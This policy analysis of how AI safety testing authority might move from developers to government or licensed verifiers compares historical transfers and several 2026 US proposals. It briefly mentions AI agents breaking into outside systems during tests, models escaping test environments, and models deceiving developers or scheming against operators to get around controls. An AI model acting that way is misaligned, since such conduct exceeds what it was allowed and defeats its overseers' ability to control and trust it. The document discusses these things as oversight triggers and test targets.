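| Company audits | The accounting profession | Enron and WorldCom | Setting standards, inspecting and disciplining auditors | Private firms run the audits; companies choose and pay them | 13 months |
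| Electricity | Power companies, through NERC | 2003 blackout | Approval of standards; binding audits and fines | NERC drafts standards; companies collect most evidence | 46 months |
| Aircraft | FAA in law, manufacturers for much of the work | Two MAX crashes | Final certificates; closer control over delegated judgements | Manufacturers design and run most tests | 8 months to the first step, 21 to the law |
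| EU rating agencies | The agencies, then briefly national supervisors | Financial crisis | Registration, inspection and fines | Agencies choose methods and issue ratings | 34 months |
| Large euro-area banks | National supervisors | Banking and debt crisis | Inspecting and judging banks; licences | Smaller banks; much of the staff; part of the response to failure | 28 months |

### State and federal examiners at the same banks

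The ECB's new role rested on the belief that national supervisors are lenient with their own banks. This is hard to test by comparing supervisors directly, because they oversee different banks and banks can often choose their supervisor. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) avoided this problem in *Inconsistent Regulators*, a study of American banking.

A 1994 law allowed state and federal examiners to take turns at state-chartered banks, instead of both examining the same bank in the same year. They switched every 12 months, or every 18 months at smaller banks. The federal examiner came from the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), depending on the bank. Since the timetable was fixed in advance, a bank could not bring in the gentler examiner when its finances got worse.

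Every bank examination ends in a rating from 1, the best, to 5. The rating covers the bank's capital, asset quality, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market risk. Agarwal and colleagues compared the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010.

In the April 2013 version of Agarwal and colleagues' paper, when a federal examiner took over from a state one, the bank's rating worsened by about a third of the amount a single bank's rating typically varies. If the two were equally strict, each should have made about half the downgrades, but federal examiners made 62%. They made 45% of the upgrades, so state examiners were also undoing some of the federal decisions. The gap was widest in the management rating, where examiners have the most room for judgement.

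Banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and made lower profits under federal examiners. Their lending did not grow more slowly, which suggests that the stricter supervision did little to reduce the supply of credit, at least in the short run.

Agarwal and colleagues consider three explanations for the leniency of state examiners:

- **Concern for the local economy.** This had the largest effect. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal ratings was about 50% wider.
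- **Weak resources.** States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, rated banks more like the federal agencies did. The number of examiners per bank and the size of the budget relative to bank assets made no clear difference.
- **Capture by the banks.** The evidence did not support this. States with more convictions of corrupt officials were no more lenient. States whose examiners often moved on to jobs in finance were stricter, perhaps because they had better examiners.

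A harsher rating can be wrong, but states with a wider gap between federal and state ratings had more bank failures, and their banks had repaid less of the federal aid they received in the financial crisis. A bank rated more harshly by federal examiners than by state examiners was also more likely to get into severe trouble later. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that these patterns do not prove that leniency caused the failures.

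In a letter about an early draft of the study, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (2012) objected that state and federal examiners share information and often agree on ratings together, so the study could not treat their examinations as separate. That description is fair, but such cooperation should shrink the measured gap rather than create one. The 2013 version also reports the same results after excluding the larger banks that both levels examine jointly.

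The association's other main objection is harder to answer. A federal agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision, was the main supervisor of Washington Mutual, whose collapse was the largest bank failure in American history. When Agarwal and colleagues extended their analysis to all American banks, they found no clear difference in strictness between that agency and state examiners after allowing for which banks each oversaw. The study therefore shows that the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were stricter than the states, but not that central supervisors always are.

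For AI, the result supports the earlier prediction that a state with many developers will tend to be too lax. It also suggests that such a state would be most lenient when its technology companies were struggling. A national government has a similar problem, since it may want its developers to stay ahead of foreign ones.

The study also found that alternating between examiners weakened supervision. Before the 1994 law, both examiners had inspected many of these banks in every cycle. After they began to alternate, ratings became more lenient than at similar banks where the system had not changed. A government that wants a state office and a federal centre to check AI models would do better to have both test the same models than to divide the models between them.

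Before the ECB took over bank supervision, Agarwal and colleagues advised Europe to build "tripwires" into its new system so that the more distant supervisor could intervene in bad times and at the largest banks. These tripwires would trigger a transfer of control just when local supervisors are most tempted to wait.

### Which industries put testing in public hands

A wider comparison can show whether these cases are typical. *Public vs Private Bodies* covers nine high-risk fields, including aviation, medical software, company accounts, radio devices and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. It divides an audit into three steps and examines who performs each: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging that evidence.

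Public bodies do more of the work themselves when an industry could seriously harm outsiders, when the risks are poorly understood, when claims are expensive to verify and when the evidence is sensitive. They also do more in industries with a few large firms, because there are fewer audits to do. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, which are numerous and less dangerous, private bodies collect and judge the security evidence, and the government checks only the private bodies.

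The study scores each field on these and related factors, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Cybersecurity at nuclear plants averages 2.66, aviation 2.43, power-grid cybersecurity 1.86 and company accounting 1.43. Advanced AI scores between 1.7 and 2.86. The lower figure is close to the scores of industries that rely mainly on private auditors, and the upper one is above every other field in the study. The comparison therefore can't show which industry AI should copy until people agree on how dangerous AI is.

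It proposes that public bodies take part directly in tests that need sensitive information or access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public oversight could audit a company's management and most of its security, and run standard question-and-answer tests.

The estimate of hundreds of public staff is also imprecise, and the study itself calls its staffing figures initial, rough approximations. It scales staff numbers from other fields to the size of the American AI industry in 2024, which it puts at $25 billion. This gives 100 to 200 people on the medical-device model, 600 to 900 on the aviation model and 1,250 to 2,000 on the nuclear cybersecurity model. The study puts the public staff for company audits at fewer than 30, which is hard to reconcile with the 930 audits that the PCAOB inspected in 2024.

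It also describes who does the work without measuring how well they do it. Aviation scores high for public involvement, yet the FAA failed to understand a critical part of the Boeing 737 MAX. A government that copied aviation's formal arrangements could easily copy that weakness too.

The study's most useful finding on when control should move is that authority can move in both directions. In aviation, healthcare and several kinds of cybersecurity, public bodies used what they learned from access to companies' information to write more standardised guidance. Over time, private auditors could take over some of the work. If AI safety testing followed this pattern, direct public testing would be most useful while the methods are new. The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of the later stage, when the public body hands over work and gradually loses the knowledge needed to check it.

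### What the transfers have in common

All five transfers followed a disaster or crisis. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe the same sequence in other cases. Congress created the agency that became the FAA in 1958, after fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft. A fatal reactor accident in 1961 and a partial meltdown in 1966 helped bring about the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. High-profile accidents also contributed to the 1976 law on medical devices.

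These examples overstate how reliably disasters move testing authority to central bodies, because they leave out the disasters that didn't. The 1965 blackout led only to a voluntary council. The audit failures of the following decade led to peer review, which Congress didn't replace for another quarter of a century. Industries often respond to a scandal first by improving their own checks, and this can satisfy legislators for a long time. The White House accord and the evaluators inside Anthropic could have the same effect, even if the companies mean well.

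A disaster seems to shift authority to a central body more easily when a plan already exists. The 2003 blackout revived a proposal that Congress had been considering for years, and NERC's voluntary rules supplied the first binding standards. The PCAOB also began by adopting the profession's existing audit standards. But its staff had to build the inspection programme without a model, and the fight over the internal-controls standard shows the risk of a new body writing demanding rules quickly.

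Authority can also move without a disaster if companies ask for it. Food manufacturers lobbied for national labelling rules in the late 1980s, when many states were considering their own. Carmakers first opposed California's emissions limits, then argued that California was a special case. They began to call for a national standard once New York and Pennsylvania considered limits too. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that federal regulation is most likely when an industry fears a growing number of state rules more than a single federal one. AI companies could reach that point before any catastrophe. Such a transfer would probably bring weaker standards than one that followed a disaster, because the companies would have more influence over its terms.

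None of the central bodies took over everything, partly because there was too much work for one body to do. The PCAOB could not audit thousands of companies, and FERC could not run the grid. But these partial transfers left some of the original conflicts of interest in place, most clearly where companies still pay their auditors and borrowers still pay rating agencies.

In two cases, the law required a federal regulator to check the new body before it began work. The SEC had 270 days to determine that the PCAOB had the capacity to do its job, and FERC had to certify NERC. These early forms of capacity certification show that a legislature can require such a finding without delaying a transfer indefinitely, although a regulator facing a legal deadline and public anger may find it hard to withhold approval.

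### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

These industries had fairly settled tests when authority moved. Accountants had been writing audit standards for about 70 years, and engineers knew how to measure voltage and frequency on a power line. People disagreed more about who should enforce the rules than about what to measure. In AI, the tests are uncertain. *Public vs Private Bodies* describes the methods for adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, as unstandardised and requiring a lot of time and expertise. A central body for AI would therefore have to develop tests while taking charge of them, and 13 months looks like a poor guide to how long that would take.

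Failures in the older industries are also common enough to learn from. Agarwal and colleagues had 15 years of ratings for many banks. Frontier AI has too few models for a similar study, so it would be hard to show, even afterwards, that moving testing authority to a central body had worked.

The cause of an AI failure may also be harder to identify. Investigators recovered the flight recorders from both MAX crashes and could identify the software as a cause. If an attacker uses an AI model to help design a pathogen, investigators might never learn which model was used or whether it made a difference. The developer's test could then have missed the danger without anyone knowing, and a trigger that required a proven disaster would never take effect.

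Waiting for a disaster is also a worse policy for AI because the first one could be far larger. Enron's collapse, the blackout and the MAX crashes caused great harm, but the country could repair its institutions afterwards, which might not be possible after the most severe AI disasters. The trigger for moving control of AI testing should therefore be a smaller sign, such as a safeguard that fails under attack or a model that gets out of its test environment. Such signs have already appeared, as AI agents broke into outside systems during tests in 2026. Legislators may well not act on them, since they passed over many smaller warnings in auditing and electricity.

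Only a handful of companies build frontier models, which makes central testing easier for AI than for auditing. The PCAOB has to choose which of thousands of audits to inspect, but a central AI body with enough staff could examine every major release. It could also start with the largest developers, as the ECB did with banks, and leave smaller ones with their existing checkers until it had more experience.

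## Comparing the proposals and their triggers for transfer

By the start of December 2026, Congress had passed none of the main proposals for dividing evaluation authority. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is still unclear what form the new majority's AI legislation will take. Any bill that fails to pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The main designs will probably return, though their details may change.

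The proposals differ in who would initially hold each function and whether any function would later change hands. Few specify what would trigger a transfer.

### Five kinds of trigger

A usable transfer trigger specifies an event, who decides that it has happened, and which function then moves to a new holder. A plan that assigns each function to a holder at the start and never moves it has a fixed division of control, even if it contains many deadlines.

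A date is the easiest trigger to define. Companies and agencies can plan for it, and nobody can dispute whether it has arrived. But control then moves whether or not the new holder is ready. Suppose an unprepared agency has a one-in-five chance of becoming competent each year (an invented figure). If the law gives it control after three years, there is a 51% chance that it won't be competent by then.

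With capacity certification, control moves only after a formal finding that the receiver can do the work. If the finding is accurate, the agency in the example never takes over too early, but the average wait is five years, and there is an 11% chance that it lasts more than ten. People who prefer the existing arrangement can prolong the wait by denying the receiver money. A certifier under pressure can shorten it by lowering the standard. The law can limit the damage from a long wait by specifying what happens if nobody has issued a certificate by a given date. For instance, it could restrict how widely developers may release their most capable models until the certificate is issued.

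Control can also move when a model becomes able to do something dangerous. This ties oversight to the risk and exempts weaker models, but somebody has to measure the ability. If the developer measures it, the results of its own test determine whether it loses control of later tests. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that people often learn what a model can do only after training or even release. This is partly why most proposals use training compute as a substitute.

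Training compute becomes a worse proxy for a model's abilities as training methods improve. If developers halved the compute needed for a given ability each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the leading AI safety bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, lets the Commerce Department raise its threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. The department therefore could not extend the bill to the model that needed less compute, even if it was just as dangerous.

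Incidents prompt legislators to act, as they did in auditing, electricity and aviation, and reveal failures that no test has covered. But the harm may already have happened, and a company that expects to lose authority after an incident has a reason to play it down. The first problem is smaller if the definition of an incident includes events that hurt nobody, as it does in the FRONTIER Act. The bill's critical safety incidents include the theft of a model's weights, the loss of control over a model, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. These would make good early triggers for a transfer. Under the bill, the developer must report them within 72 hours and Commerce may order an extra assessment, but no function moves permanently.

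Finally, the law can leave the transfer to a new legislative vote. Legislators can then use what the country has learned, and the new arrangement has a clear democratic mandate. But reasons unrelated to AI may keep them from voting, in which case the law's default determines who has control. A deadlock in Congress returns control to whoever had it before if the agency's authority expires without a vote, and leaves it with the agency if that authority continues.

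### Plans that start with the developer

Belfield's paper describes the longest path from company testing to public control. Three of its four institutions are international or allied bodies, and the fourth is a system of domestic regulation with four phases, which deal with different subjects and could overlap:

1. Companies notify the government before a large training run. Later they submit a risk assessment, and eventually they may need approval before training starts.
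2. Companies tell the government how they protect their models from theft, then meet stricter security standards as the models become more capable.
3. Companies report their large data centres. Auditors later receive usage reports and may inspect the chips.
4. Companies share the results of their own safety tests. Public institutes then run tests too, during training as well as afterwards, and in time a regulator decides whether the company may release the model.

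A dissatisfied regulator could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training of the model. Governments would enforce the system by stopping companies that refused oversight from accumulating the chips needed for a frontier training run.

The fourth phase puts its steps in a sensible order. A public institute would learn to test while the company still made the decisions, which was the cheaper way for an agency to learn in the earlier cost example. But the paper links the steps with phrases such as "over time" and "in time", and names neither an event that would start the next step nor anyone who would decide when to take it. Belfield expects the existing structures to create pressure to close loopholes. That pressure has been modest so far, since neither the United States nor Britain has moved from voluntary testing to letting a regulator decide on release.

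OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, published in June 2026, would make the federal test compulsory but go no further. Large developers would evaluate their models for severe risks, publish frameworks and reports, and hire an independent auditor each year to check compliance. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISSI (the blueprint uses its earlier name, CAISI), would evaluate each model before release. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) says that CAISSI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead with one if CAISSI missed a deadline.

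The deadline prevents an underfunded or hostile agency from holding up every model by doing nothing, but it also makes the requirement depend on CAISSI's staffing. Suppose five developers each release three major models a year, the deadline is 30 days, and one CAISSI team needs all 30 days for each model. The team could finish about 12 of the 15. Two teams could finish them all if the releases were evenly spaced, but if four models arrived in the same week, two would be released without a completed test. A better rule would pause the deadline when CAISSI reported a specific danger and explained what further test it needed.

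Khan's main objection is that the blueprint lists as duties things that still have to be built in sequence. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, and no established supply of certified auditors. The blueprint would have CAISSI develop the methods with the companies it will measure. Khan calls this a choice about speed, because the government could obtain model access and hire the specialists itself. She adds that with only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment might be both quicker to set up and more independent than a private auditing industry.

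Undefined terms could also delay the system. The duty to evaluate depends on "severe risk", which the blueprint doesn't define. Khan compares the blueprint's "critical safety incident" with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years later, the government still hadn't settled on a definition of a reportable incident under that law. A transfer of control triggered by an incident could be delayed in the same way.

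Anthropic's proposals would let the government stop a model. According to Khan, the framework the company published in June resembled aircraft certification, in that the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. The draft bill Anthropic later showed members of Congress seems to set a higher bar, although a company spokesperson said it represents the same proposals.

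Under the draft, developers would test their own models, and outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each developer regularly. An evaluator that found a listed imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell Commerce, which could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the risk would have to be foreseeable and near-term, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

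A failed test might not meet that standard. If an evaluator found that a model gave beginners substantial help with a pathogen, but nobody knew of a group planning to use it, a judge could reasonably decide that the harm was not imminent. But a hearing would force the government to explain itself, which Anthropic said the government had failed to do when it suspended two of the company's models in June. The draft would also bar every other agency from suspending a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that clause, but a company in its position could reasonably want one known procedure.

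Anthropic's draft bill would leave the release decision with the developer unless a judge found an emergency, however good the evaluators or the Commerce Department became. The companies could pay the evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. In early November, Baker Botts still described the bill as an early, private draft.

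### Plans that start with licensed verifiers

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the draft would establish CAISSI in law, again under its earlier name, and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current budget. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would write their own frameworks and hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by CAISSI. The same IVO would carry out both the compliance check and the adequacy check.

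The draft would set this division from the start. Only its preemption clause was scheduled to change, expiring after three years, which would restore some powers to the states without moving any federal function. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because of the preemption clause.

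The sponsors then divided the draft into separate bills and rewrote its safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act. The new version has three tiers of duties, and each developer must also meet the duties of the tiers below its own:

- Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations publishes a report on each new model.
- A large developer publishes a framework and hires an outside party each year to check compliance with it. To count as large, a developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years.
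- A very large developer also hires a licensed IVO to judge whether its framework and safeguards are adequate. The thresholds for this tier are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending.

The bill therefore separates the two checks that the June draft had combined. The compliance auditor needs expertise but no licence. The developer pays for the audit, but neither party may have a financial interest in the other. An IVO checks adequacy, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security licenses and oversees it. The Under Secretary also sets minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law and reviews them every year.

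The IVO holds much of the power over testing. When it applies for a licence, it proposes its own benchmarks, methods and procedure for correcting problems. Once hired by a developer, it reports at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to say how it will respond to the recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to give its opinion of the response. A developer that ignores this procedure can be penalised $1 million a day. The bill sets no specific penalty for a developer that answers on time but declines the advice, though the Under Secretary's rules may specify when corrective action is compulsory.

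The bill counts safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very dangerous model could pass that test. For example, a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm has an expected harm of $10 billion, so it would pass if its expected benefits were $20 billion. The IVO would have to estimate both figures, and the developer would know most about the benefits. The bill would also give a private body much of the responsibility for deciding how large a chance of disaster the public should accept in return for useful products, which is a political question.

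The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce a separate emergency power to suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would last 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and could continue only if the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, then go to court. This power is stronger than the one in Anthropic's draft, under which Commerce has to persuade a judge before the model stops. Under both proposals, control returns to the developer when the emergency ends.

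The FRONTIER Act also contains a transfer trigger. A very large developer must hire an IVO within one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity to accept a client. A developer that enters the top tier later has 90 days, if that gives it more time. When the duty begins, the adequacy check moves from the developer to the IVO.

Under this trigger, companies are not ordered to hire a verifier that doesn't exist, but the duty can begin before there are enough verifiers for all of them. Suppose five developers are in the top tier and the only licensed IVO can serve two of them. A year later, all five have a legal duty that three cannot meet. The bill could instead have required enough capacity for every developer, in each type of risk. It requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on how many IVOs exist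 and whether they can meet demand. Those reports would reveal a shortage but would not change the trigger.

The bill also sets no deadline for the Under Secretary to issue the first licence; its 180-day deadline applies only to the licensing rules. Until a licence is issued, developers keep judging whether their own frameworks are adequate. A Commerce Department that disliked the policy could prolong this by delaying licences or making them hard to get.

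Supporters see the IVO system as a way to develop the science of AI safety testing. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner argues that the government shouldn't simply pay CAISSI to run the tests, because adequate tests don't exist yet. It argues that licensing would attract money and talent to groups that now depend on whatever access they can negotiate. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, likes the bill because it relies on the judgement of licensed bodies and keeps detailed technical standards out of the law.

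These are good arguments for funding verifiers, but they create a problem for the licence. Before granting one, the Under Secretary must find that every part of an applicant's plan is adequate to achieve acceptable safety. If nobody knows which tests would achieve that, a cautious official may license no one, and the duty will never begin. A less cautious official may approve a plan on weak evidence. People harmed after a bad assessment would have little recourse against the IVO, because the bill makes licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

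Obernolte introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that in September he hoped for a November hearing and thought the separate bills could come together for a floor vote in December. By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without him, according to Lau and colleagues. Her version would reportedly widen incident reporting, require audits related to recursive self-improvement and preempt fewer state laws. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reported that John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted their own Senate bill on catastrophic risk.

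### Plans that start with the government

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would begin with federal tests and decide on permanent rules afterwards. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, dates from September 2025 and has not become law. Biometric Update reported that the Energy Department would have 90 days from enactment to start standardised tests, some of them classified, of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Testers would look for signs that a model could escape control, help a foreign adversary build weapons, threaten critical infrastructure or scheme against its operators.

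The programme would move responsibility for designing tests, running them and judging the results to a federal department on a fixed date. Developers would have to join before deploying a model, but they would not have to pass the tests, so the release decision would stay with them. Representative Josh Gottheimer's bill on cyber risks goes further and would generally require developers to carry out the National Security Agency's recommendations before deployment.

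The Energy Department has an advantage over a new agency because its national laboratories already have secure computers and staff with security clearances. But 90 days is very little time, because the department could not start by borrowing established standards, as the audit regulator did after Enron.

The rest of the transfer would depend on a vote. Within 360 days, the department would send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent oversight. The bill text on congress.wiki requires the recommendation to draw on results from the testing programme and propose standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. The options also include a new agency and even nationalisation, according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, an analysis by MIRI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence.

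This is a better use of a fresh vote than promising to revisit the subject, because legislators would have up to nine months of test results, gathered under one method, before they decided who should control releases. The weakness is that if Congress received the plan and did nothing, the department would have test results but no power to stop a model that did badly. Congress would also have to pass a joint resolution to change which models the programme covered, so a deadlock could leave the programme testing the wrong models.

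*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would give the government more control from the beginning. It covers developers that have used at least 10²⁶ operations on a model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A federal regulator would set binding minimum standards for these developers' frameworks in five areas: biological, nuclear and similar weapons; offensive cyber abilities; the automation of AI research; harmful manipulation; and autonomy, including loss of control. The regulator could change the technical requirements, but not in ways that reduced public protection.

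Government examiners would carry out compliance and adequacy checks from the start. Some would test models, while a standing team modelled on bank supervision examined the developer's practices. Over time, compliance checks could move outward to private verifiers in three phases:

1. The government conducts every examination.
2. In each area of risk, the government and one accredited IVO both examine the developer, which chooses the IVO.
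3. Two IVOs examine the developer. It chooses one, and the government assigns the other.

A work area moves to the next phase only when a designated official, such as the Secretary of Commerce, uses fixed criteria to certify that enough accredited capacity exists. Cyber checks could be in the third phase while manipulation checks were still in the first. The plan has a safe default because the government would keep the work if the market for verifiers never developed. Even in the third phase, the government would conduct some examinations in every area, which should help it keep the skills to check the IVOs.

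ARI would never delegate the adequacy check, because that judgement shapes the next set of public standards. The FRONTIER Act permanently assigns the check to private bodies. ARI has the better argument, since judging a framework means deciding how much danger is acceptable. The two plans also differ on liability. ARI would give IVOs some liability protection while the government examined the same area, then reduce it as more came to depend on the IVOs' work.

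ARI's main reason for using private verifiers is the volume of work. It thinks the government can keep its expertise but probably can't examine every developer continuously. However, the government's workload would fall only in the third phase. With five developers and five areas of risk, the government would have to do 25 examinations in each cycle of the first phase. In the second phase, it would still do 25, the IVOs would do another 25, and somebody would have to investigate any serious disagreements. The second phase is still useful as a trial, because officials could compare an IVO's findings with their own before relying on them.

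The plan has two larger gaps. It calls for fixed criteria without listing them, though the choice of criteria would largely decide how soon a transfer happened. It also requires a finding of capacity before work moves from the government to verifiers, but not before the earlier and bigger transfer from developers to the government. An understaffed federal examiner would take over on the first day and could miss more dangerous models than the developer does.

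In an emergency, a few senior officials could halt development or release immediately. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI expects such orders to be rare because developers' frameworks would contain their own conditions for stopping. If a developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work on the model would halt until they resolved the disagreement.

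The whole system, including the federal standards and examinations, would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Congress would have reviews of each function to guide its vote. ARI's blueprint is a policy statement and still needs statutory text and a sponsor.

Three House members announced the newest proposal on 19 November. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, have outsiders check developers' work, and let the government impose civil penalties and stop models in an emergency. It would set a federal minimum that states could exceed. The sponsors have published an outline and are still taking advice on the text. In the announcement, they say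 the law would adapt as the technology changed, but they name no event that would move a function from one holder to another.

### Which plans would move authority later

The table shows who would hold each function under the eight proposals. It combines test design and testing because most of them give both to the same bodies.

| Plan | Sets the standard | Designs and runs tests | Judges results | Acts on results | What would move later |
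|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Government, drawing on industry and standards bodies | Developer, then public institutes too | Developer, then regulator | Developer, then regulator | Testing and release decisions, with no stated trigger |
| OpenAI blueprint | Law sets duties; developer writes framework | Developer and CAISSI | CAISSI, as advice; auditor on compliance | Developer | Nothing |
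| Anthropic draft bill | Law sets duties; developer writes plan | Developer and registered evaluators | Registered evaluators | Developer; a judge in an emergency | Nothing |
| Great American AI Act draft | Law sets duties; developer writes framework | Developer and licensed IVO; CAISSI can also evaluate | Licensed IVO on compliance and adequacy | Developer; fines for breaches | No federal function |
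| FRONTIER Act | Commerce sets minimum requirements | Developer and licensed IVO | Outside auditor on compliance; licensed IVO on adequacy | Developer; Commerce in an emergency | Adequacy check, after Commerce licenses an IVO with capacity |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Congress, after the department's plan | Energy Department | Energy Department | Developer, if it joins the programme | Standards and release powers, if Congress votes for them |
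| ARI | Federal regulator | Developer and government; later IVOs too | Government on adequacy; government and later IVOs on compliance | Government, with court review of emergency orders | Compliance checks, by certification in each area of risk |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Federal law | Not announced | Outside checker | Civil penalties; emergency power | Nothing announced |

Only the FRONTIER Act and ARI's plan have a trigger with all three parts, and both triggers depend on the capacity of private verifiers. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill schedules the advice that would precede a transfer but leaves the transfer itself to a later Congress. Belfield describes only the direction in which control would move. The other four proposals fix the division of control, though two include emergency powers that could temporarily take a decision away from the developer.

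No plan requires a federal agency to show that it can test or judge models before it receives the power to do so, and none uses a smaller incident, such as a model escaping from its test environment, to move the adequacy check to the government permanently. An amendment to the FRONTIER Act could add both rules. A critical safety incident, as the Act defines it, would trigger the transfer. If CAISSI had been found ready, the government would take over at once. Otherwise, Commerce would limit the model's release until CAISSI was ready.

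### One model under three plans

Suppose a very large developer plans to release a new model in 30 days. Its own tests put the model just below the danger threshold for biological weapons. But the tests used weak prompting, and the model would give a beginner substantial help with a pathogen. The developer has followed its framework and believes the model is safe.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer sends the model to CAISSI. If CAISSI has an available team with biological expertise, it may discover the problem and report it. The developer can then delay the release or dispute the finding and go ahead. If CAISSI is still testing when the deadline arrives, the developer may release the model anyway. The annual audit doesn't help, because the developer complied with its own framework.

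Under the FRONTIER Act, the result depends on when Commerce granted the first licence. Suppose that was nine months ago. The developer has three more months to hire an IVO, so for now it needs only a compliance audit. It passes the audit and releases the model on time. If it hires an IVO on the last permitted day, the first adequacy report could arrive six months later, when the model has been on sale for about eight months. An IVO that then found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours, and Commerce could suspend the model. If the developer had released the weights, the suspension could not recall copies already made.

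If Commerce had granted the licence two years ago, an IVO would already be operating. It might catch the weak prompting before release and recommend better tests, but the bill would not make the developer wait for the IVO's approval.

Under ARI's plan, the government judges whether the developer's testing method meets the federal standard. A competent examiner repeats the biological tests with better prompting and finds the danger. The framework then fails the adequacy check, and the release stops while the developer and the regulator resolve the dispute. The check works the same way whether or not verifiers have taken over compliance work in biology.

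This comparison uses invented probabilities to show what each result depends on. It assumes that any competent outside tester finds the danger 80% of the time, and that a developer free to ignore the finding acts on it 75% of the time. If CAISSI finishes 60% of its tests before the deadline, OpenAI's plan prevents the release of a dangerous model in 36% of cases (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.75). The FRONTIER Act prevents no releases before the IVO duty begins, and 60% afterwards if the IVO tests the model before release. ARI's plan prevents 80%, because the developer can't overrule the finding. But if the government had examiners for only half the models when the law took effect, ARI's figure would drop to 40%, slightly above the 36% for OpenAI's plan, under which CAISSI can't block a release.

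## Deciding what the states keep

A federal law on AI testing would have to settle what happens to state laws on the subject. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws imposing duties on developers of frontier models, but Congress has not. Congress could cancel the state duties, add to them, or delegate some federal work to states that prove they can do it.

### What the three laws require

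California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 have transparency rules that Bullock calls substantially identical. A large developer must publish its safety framework and, with each new model, a model card. The card describes the model's abilities and limits and gives the results of the developer's safety tests, which the developer chooses.

The state laws differ most on audits. Illinois requires one, while California and New York ask developers only whether they used an outside evaluator. CSIS found that California's legislators added a mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed it from the final text. New York's legislators dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition.

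| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Audit duty not yet in effect in July 2026 |
| Testing | Developer assesses severe risks with tests it chooses | Same | Same |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Compulsory |
| Incident reports | Deadline depends on severity | Within 72 hours | Required |

The New York date comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

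Each state therefore has a role in three of the five functions. It sets part of the standard, judges breaches of its own statute, and can penalise them.

New York has slightly more control over the standard, because its Department of Financial Services can write some rules. Illinois gives part of the judging to a private auditor paid by the developer. Bullock points out that SB 315 gives no agency express power to write rules for these audits. It requires only that auditors be competent and follow generally accepted standards, which hardly exist yet for frontier AI.

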